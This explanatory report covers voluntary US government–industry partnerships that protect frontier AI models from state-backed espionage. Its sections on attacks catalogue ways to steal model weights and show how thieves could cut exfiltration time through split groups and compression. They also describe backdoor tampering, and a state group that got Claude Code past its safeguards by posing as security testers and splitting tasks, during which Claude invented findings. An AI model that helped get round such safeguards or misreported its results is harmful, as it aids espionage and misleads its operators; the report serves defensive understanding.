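# Voluntary AI Security Partnerships Between Government and Industry Against State-Backed Espionage

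## What are voluntary AI security partnerships, and why do governments use them?

A voluntary AI security partnership is an arrangement in which a government and one or more AI companies agree, without legal compulsion, to exchange access, information or help to protect advanced AI models from foreign states. A company might let government specialists examine a model before its release. An intelligence agency might warn a company that a particular hacking group is targeting its staff, or help it design a data centre that would be hard for the group to break into. Most of the arrangements so far are American, and American officials and companies most often name China as the threat.

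### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is built. That level keeps rising. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first American commitments, limited companies' promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. It listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models that a new one had to exceed, and all three are now long out of date. The similar term "covered frontier model" dates from 2026 and refers more narrowly to a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold that the US government sets.

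Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission or monitoring. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Much of AI security is therefore the old problem of controlling who can access files and detecting when someone takes them.

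A state-backed actor is a person or group that a government directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. An accuser needs much more evidence to show that an intelligence service gave a hacker orders than to show that police left a criminal gang alone.

A company can join or leave a voluntary framework without legal penalty, whereas it must follow binding regulation, which an authority can enforce. Companies in a voluntary framework may still face other kinds of pressure. No court could enforce the accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, but President Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

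On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to use the terms "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents.

### Espionage, ordinary theft and lawful research

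American law has treated economic espionage as a separate crime since 1996. *Economic espionage* (2021), section 1831 of title 18 of the United States Code, makes it illegal to knowingly steal, copy or receive a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a "foreign agent". It also covers attempts and conspiracies. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs avoided through the theft, so if a stolen AI model saved an organisation $400 million in research, the maximum fine would be at least $1.2 billion.

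The foreign link makes the offence espionage, and it can be hard to prove. The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, defines a foreign instrumentality as any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of such a government. A ministry's laboratory plainly qualifies as an instrumentality, but a private AI company in a country whose government has wide influence over business is a harder case. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, lists the foreign benefit first among the elements that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

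Whether the statute applies depends on who stands to gain, so the thief need not work for any state. An employee who has never met a foreign official can commit economic espionage if he knows that a state-owned laboratory will benefit from what he takes. A hacker whom a government tolerates, and who steals only for himself, is a state-backed actor in the sense above but may fall outside section 1831.

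He could still be charged with ordinary trade-secret theft under Section 1832, which does not require a foreign government to be involved. Prosecutors must show that the thief meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, as an AI company's secrets normally do.

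Competitors may lawfully learn a great deal about each other. Section 1839, the definitions section of the same chapter in the United States Code (2021), defines "improper means" of getting a secret to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The definition excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means.

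Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory copies its secret training code. If she takes the code to a start-up across town, she would likely be charged under section 1832. If she gives it to a laboratory owned by a foreign ministry, section 1831 applies. Researchers abroad who work out the same method from the laboratory's published papers commit no offence. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify, especially when the person doing it uses disguised accounts.

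All of these provisions apply to the thief, so a company that guards its weights poorly breaks none of them. Voluntary partnerships try to improve how potential victims protect themselves.

### What each side has that the other lacks

AI companies hold both the models and the logs of who signed in, from where, and what they asked a model to do. Any sign of an attack on a model or its weights will usually appear in those logs first. Governments have no equivalent view. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that the US government funded and helped develop many earlier technologies, and so had direct knowledge of them, whereas frontier AI was developed in private firms and remains fairly opaque to officials. Companies already share some of what they see with each other. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI work together to monitor attackers.

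Governments know things about attackers that no company can lawfully find out. Their agencies intercept foreign communications and can sometimes link an anonymous intrusion to a particular government office. Police and prosecutors can search, arrest and charge. Government laboratories also employ testers who can check models against secrets that companies cannot use. Judging whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, requires knowledge that is classified in the United States. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

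CSET argues for cooperation because it judges the most advanced American models to be "currently vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party", which could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own purposes. This assessment does not claim that such a theft has taken place. CSET also gives a technical reason to think companies cannot fix the problem alone. A model in wide commercial use has to answer requests from huge numbers of strangers, so its developer cannot simply isolate the weights, and developing even the option to protect some weights against a state-level attacker could take years. The same difficulties limit what less demanding forms of partnership can achieve. Agencies can share warnings and good practice now, as CSET recommends, but the highest level of security may need a coordinated effort by several agencies.

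Some intelligence would expose a source if an agency shared it, and companies worry about the legal risks of sharing. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information firms may give each other under antitrust and export control rules, and on when material they voluntarily give an agency might become public. Even voluntary partnerships can therefore depend on legislators or regulators to make them workable.

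Governments use voluntary partnerships partly because they can start them sooner than they can pass laws. CSET expected comprehensive legislation to be years away, while agencies could begin many of its proposals with their existing powers and budgets. Politics is another reason, at least in Washington since 2025, where the Trump administration has treated regulation of AI developers as a threat to the American lead. But CSET notes that companies may hesitate to report harmful incidents for fear of damaging their reputations, and says that legislation may be necessary if they do not disclose critical information voluntarily.

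Six bodies appear again and again in these arrangements:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), gathers foreign signals intelligence and decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure.
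- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and trade-secret theft inside the United States.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests AI models and keeps voluntary channels open to their developers.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, shapes the administration's AI policy.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats.

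### From the 2023 commitments to the measures of 2026

The American series began in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the eight commitments matter most for espionage. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders by limiting access to staff whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment. They also promised to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments, including on attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies joined in September. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments,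 promising to manage severe risks and to be open with outsiders about how they do it.

The companies intended their 2023 promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the Biden White House described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI in 2025 and in July of that year published its AI Action Plan. Several of its proposals, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, concern the security of models:

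- Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, with CAISI, should work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders.
- Agencies and industry should write standards for high-security data centres. These would serve military and intelligence users and withstand the most capable state attackers.
- The Department of Homeland Security should lead a new AI information-sharing centre, or AI-ISAC, to spread warnings about threats across critical industries.
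- CAISI should test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.
- Intelligence agencies should collect and distribute information on foreign frontier AI projects.

These were recommendations to federal agencies and placed no duty on any company. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) next lists a December 2025 order against a patchwork of state AI laws and a March 2026 National Cyber Strategy. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June 2026, with a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to covered frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps agencies from treating the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but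 the administration was no longer presenting voluntary cooperation as a step toward one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads the order as an attempt to govern AI mainly through cybersecurity, procurement and infrastructure policy, without a regulatory regime for AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, left slightly more room for legislation. Under the one-page text, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, its measures might eventually become part of laws or regulations. The signatories agreed to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Because the accord was voluntary, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could attend the White House meeting without signing, as the Hindustan Times reported he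 did.

Only some of these initiatives mainly target foreign theft. The 2023 commitments and the Action Plan address it directly. Executive Order 14409 declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its working provisions deal mostly with cyber defence and early access to models. The September accord concerns the models' capabilities and behaviour.

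| Date | Initiative | Parties | Threat addressed | What the parties exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government; seven companies, then eight more | Theft or leak of unreleased weights; misuse of models | Promises on security and testing; information about risks |
| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Leading AI developers; governments | Severe harm from advanced models | Promises on risk management and transparency |
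| July 2025 | AI Action Plan (proposals) | US agencies; AI developers | Hackers, insiders, dangerous capabilities | Security help, threat warnings, model testing |
| In place by June 2026 | Frontier Model Forum information-sharing agreement | The forum's six member companies | Vulnerabilities, attacks, worrying capabilities | Warnings and technical information |
| In place by June 2026 | CAISI's voluntary channels | CAISI; individual developers | National security risks from models | Information about models and risks |
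| June 2026 | Early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 | NSA, CISA, Treasury and other agencies; AI developers | Models with advanced hacking ability | Early model access; assessments of capability |
| June 2026 | AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA, CISA; AI industry; infrastructure operators | Flaws in widely used software | Reports of flaws; patches |
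| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House; six technology companies | Dangerous capabilities and unintended conduct of models | Promises on controls and audits; shared standards |

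## What do state-backed actors try to steal, misuse or sabotage?

A foreign state can steal a finished model, or the knowledge needed to build one, from an American AI company or from a supplier with weaker defences. It can also tamper with a model, or open an account and use the model for its own hacking. The public evidence for these threats is uneven. Juries have convicted insiders of stealing technical secrets, and companies have described state hackers using their models, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

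The degree of government responsibility also varies. An operation can be state-directed (ordered or paid for by the government), state-tolerated, or commercial (carried out for the operators' own profit). Accusers often leave this vague by using terms such as "China-linked". *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, says that six Chinese firms distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which alleges state tolerance but not state direction.

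### Theft of model weights

Whoever steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of making them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Both models are now old, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind today's most powerful models in the billions of dollars.

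The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but this is a small obstacle. RAND considers an architecture harder to keep secret than weights, because many more employees need to know it and a single engineer can memorize it. An attacker might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

Stolen weights lose value as the developer releases newer models, so a state that wants to keep up has to steal again or learn how the developer trains its models.

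The closest public cases to state theft of a leading AI model are leaks. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had given it to selected researchers. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Nobody has linked a state to either leak. Both came through people who already had authorised copies, and afterwards anyone, including governments, could download the files.

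At least one attempt to target a leading AI developer's staff is also public. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malicious software to its employees, and that OpenAI's filters had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes. OpenAI did not show who was directing the group or that it was after model weights. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

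The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by skilled, persistent groups usually go undetected for years. A victim that discovers one may have reasons to keep quiet, and so may an intelligence agency that learned of the theft by spying on the thief.

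### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report supplies the vocabulary that companies and officials now use for this problem. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, staff of frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They catalogued 38 ways to get at weights, in nine classes:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines by way of software flaws;
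- taking over existing credentials, for example by deceiving an employee;
- breaking the access control system itself;
- going around the main defences, for example through a less protected extra copy;
- attacks specific to AI, including imitation of a model through its outputs;
- reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping on equipment;
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in;
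- attacks through suppliers of equipment, software or services;
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

Most of these are old methods of espionage. The researchers looked for a real-world example of each and found one for the vast majority. They also kept some attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said had occurred in cases that remain secret.

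They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to carry out each attack against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The likelihood depends on the attacker, so they defined five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, which a system reaches when it can probably withstand attackers of that grade.

| Attacker grade | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level | Examples of what the level adds |
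|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Access logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept on servers only, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
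| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Protection against the best-resourced state operations |

Each level includes every measure of the levels below it. The OC grades describe operations, and the same intelligence service can mount a cheap operation against one company and an enormous one against another. Even the most advanced states run OC5 operations infrequently, while RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. This frequency matters because the scores are per attempt. If a single operation had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success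 in ten independent attempts would be 65 per cent.

Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that stops every criminal gang could still be vulnerable to a state using one of them. Moving from SL2 to SL3 also matters because SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The scores summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. They gave similar answers on ordinary hacking but differed widely on the theft of information from signals that equipment leaks, and on whether states hold large stocks of unknown software flaws. The upper half of the scale, which matters most for state espionage, therefore rests on the judgements the experts agreed on least. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

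The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If that is right, a gang graded OC3 can acquire abilities that the experts attributed only to OC4, and the measures listed under SL3 will no longer stop it. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first set of detailed requirements for reaching that level in AI data centres, where the rules must still let researchers work productively and update their systems.

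It is hard to rate companies on the scale from outside. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems.

### Why limits on outgoing data matter

One of the SL4 measures, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, works because weights are huge and a model's answers are small. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes. Take weights of exactly one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send them out is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

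- At 100 megabits a second, 8 trillion ÷ 100 million = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

With the faster connection, a thief who starts on Friday evening has the whole model by Saturday afternoon, before most of the security team is back at work. The same theft takes three months over the slower connection, which gives the defenders more time to notice it.

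A group of machines could still serve a great many customers over the slower connection, because one megabit per second is enough for roughly 30,000 tokens of plain English text every second. A very large service would need more total capacity, so its developer would have to divide the machines into groups and cap each group's connection.

That division is the first weakness in the example, because a thief who controls ten groups can take a tenth of the weights from each and cut the time from 93 days to about nine. The thief can also compress the weights by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. With both methods, the theft takes a little over two days.

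The calculation also holds only if all stolen data leaves through the limited connection. An insider could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket, which is why SL4 also prohibits devices near the storage equipment. An attacker who has taken over the machine that enforces the limit can raise it, so RAND asks for enforcement in hardware. Even a perfect limit only delays theft, and the delay helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic.

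Limiting how fast data can leave a network does not protect small secrets. Even at 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte file containing the key lines of a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second to send out.

### Theft of training methods and chip designs by insiders

A few lines describing an algorithmic insight may be worth more to a competitor than a set of weights, because they can help it build its next model as well as its current one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 framework to such insights. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes five "insight security levels", matched to the same grades of attacker as in the 2024 framework.

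Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means few people or systems hold a complete secret. Weights are stored in known files, but a training method can be in code, messages, experiment records and the memories of the people who worked on it, any of whom could pass it on in a short conversation. The lower levels mostly extend normal company practice. Against the most capable states, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these as major sacrifices because research depends on people discussing their work. They leave each organisation to decide which of its secrets justify them.

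The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its graphics-processor systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor could use them to learn how Google trains and runs large models. The seven categories of secrets did not include any model's weights.

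Meanwhile, Ding was building a career in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Zhisuan claimed in a document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his identity card while he was in China to make him appear to be in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

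Prosecutors charged him with 14 counts, one of economic espionage and one of trade-secret theft for each category of secret. They cited his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China to match international levels of computing power, and argued that he meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities. His lawyer replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on every count on 29 January 2026 after three hours of deliberation, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

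Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place. The problem was that the uploads ended in spring 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes the judge as finding it "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. He also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

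On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

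On the evidence the judge accepted, Ding's theft was commercial, and he hoped to build a company on what he stole. He applied for state support, but prosecutors did not prove that the state had asked for anything. That could change on appeal, as the Justice Department is challenging the loss of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

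On 19 October, without waiting for the courts, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

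In a similar earlier case, Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from the chip designer Broadcom shortly before he left, then consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. This theft also looks commercial, but Kim used the stolen material in his new job, which prosecutors did not show Ding to have done.

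Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight secret hacking tools from the American defence contractor that employed him and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Each tool exploited a software flaw that had no patch. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), the broker openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams stole the tools for money, but a state could end up with them. An AI company may therefore be attacked with tools stolen from a firm it has no connection to.

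North Korea has placed operatives inside Western companies. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American technology firms under false identities. Anthropic described the main purpose as earning money for the government, so the scheme was state-directed but not mainly an attempt to steal AI secrets. The same kind of job could still give an operative access to those secrets, and RAND lists placing job candidates as a method of attack.

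### Intrusion into suppliers and cloud hosts

An AI company's secrets also sit on equipment that other companies own or maintain. Developers rent computing power from cloud providers, build on third-party software and give contractors access to their systems. An attacker who compromises one of these suppliers may reach the developer while bypassing its defences, and may also reach the supplier's other customers. RAND's discussion of SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

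The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service shows what a state can gain by breaking into a cloud host. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in 2024 that a group affiliated with China had obtained a key that Microsoft's systems used to confirm users' identities. The group used it to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The attackers did not get in through any mistake by the victims, and Microsoft could not establish how they had obtained the key. The board described the aim as espionage, which makes this an official allegation of state-directed hacking. China denied involvement.

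The target was government email, but the case shows that an AI developer could follow every rule for its own staff and machines and still depend on how well its host protects a key. It does not show that anyone reached an AI company's weights this way.

### Tampering with data or models

An attacker with enough access might change a model instead of copying it. They could slip in training data that teaches the model a hidden behaviour, or alter the training code or the stored weights. The changed model might write insecure software when a prompt contains a certain phrase, or perform badly after a military has come to rely on it. A less noticeable form of sabotage would be to spoil training runs so that a competitor wastes months.

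Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has altered a frontier model. The nearest precedent in RAND's report is an intrusion into Google. RAND cites a 2010 press report that the hackers had been able to alter source code, which doesn't show that they did. Google said at the time that the attack came from China but did not prove who had ordered it.

Tampering would be harder to detect than theft in one respect, because no large file has to leave the company's systems. The transfer limits in the earlier calculation would not help, so a company would have to check what goes into its models and whether its stored copies have changed. RAND's 2024 security levels include some of these checks, but the levels are designed to prevent the theft of weights, and the report excludes the poisoning of training data from its scope. A high security level is therefore little evidence that a company is protected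 against tampering.

### Using a company's own model for state hacking

A state can also misuse a frontier model through a customer account. It needs some way around the safeguards, and the account is usually under a false identity. It can then use the model for work that otherwise takes trained people a long time, such as studying targets, writing code and sorting through stolen data.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mainly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate text, fix code and draft material for deceptive emails. OpenAI judged at the time that its models gave them only limited help beyond what other tools already offered.

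*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a much more ambitious operation. In mid-September the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. It told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

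The report gave some reasons for caution. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had found, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

Outside specialists complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and did not publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that would let other defenders look for the same group. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of technical traces. Another specialist, Dan Tentler, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

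Tentler's doubt is less convincing now because agents carry out much longer and harder tasks than they did in 2025. Attribution is still a problem. Anthropic's word is the basis for calling the case state-directed, and the company holds the logs and has a commercial interest in how people see its model and its vigilance.

By late 2026, journalists and US officials, as well as AI companies, were reporting signs of AI-assisted espionage. On 4 December the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool called Artex in recent breaches of American government networks. US officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The FBI's National Crime Information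 Center had also been compromised, and officials thought Artex had likely played a part.

According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, a Chinese engineer released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, and attackers then adapted it. The tool rapidly tries known flaws that many organisations at once may not yet have patched. CISA warned the same week that it was seeing attackers use such tools more often. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, quotes an Atlantic Council fellow as saying that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to take up new tools.

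The extent of the breaches is still unclear, and calling them "China-linked" does not establish that Beijing ordered them. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and objected to the use of cybersecurity "to smear China". President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us", treating state involvement as routine.

Tools that anyone can download make it harder to identify an attacker, because a criminal and an intelligence officer may leave the same traces. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. A developer can ban a spy from its service, as Anthropic did, but it cannot stop him from running a tool like Artex on his own machines.

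Chinese officials also describe US AI models as a threat to China. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

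## How are models copied through their answers, and is that theft?

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. A customer who asks ordinary questions and saves the answers to train a competing model is much harder to spot than a spy who uses the model to plan break-ins. During 2026, American AI companies, followed by the US government, accused Chinese firms of distilling American models secretly and on a huge scale. Limits on how fast data can leave a network don't prevent distillation, because the answers are what the developer sells.

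### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Someone who wanted to improve a student's programming would go through roughly these steps:

1. Write or generate a large number of prompts that cover the skill, such as requests to fix faulty programs.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers. With a commercial model this usually happens through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which a customer's software sends requests.
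3. Throw out the bad answers. For programs this is easy, since a computer can run each one and keep those that work.
4. Train the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.
5. Test the student on new problems, and collect more answers where it is still weak.

In step 4, training adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives the teacher's answer a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave each token of that answer. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 10 per cent, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 50 per cent, the error is about 0.7. After millions of such adjustments, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

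Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. (Toner leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) Originally, the student model copied all of the teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher rated a photograph as 90 per cent likely to show a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and 1 per cent a car, the student also learned that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Customers of a commercial language model normally see only the finished text, so distillers use the teacher mainly to write training data.

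The most useful data often includes the teacher model's reasoning steps, known as its chain of thought. The answer to a mathematics problem alone teaches the student model one fact, while the steps teach it a method that works on other problems. Several developers hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of prompting models to write out their reasoning despite such restrictions.

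Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models in their research. Toner says that companies largely accept academic use as long as nobody is building a commercial competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers may authorise distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of such attacks, calls the technique legitimate and widely used.

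### What a distilled copy lacks

A developer cannot steal an entire model through distillation, as Toner told the senators. Distillation lets the developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but they still need their own model, chips to train it on and people who know how to do it.

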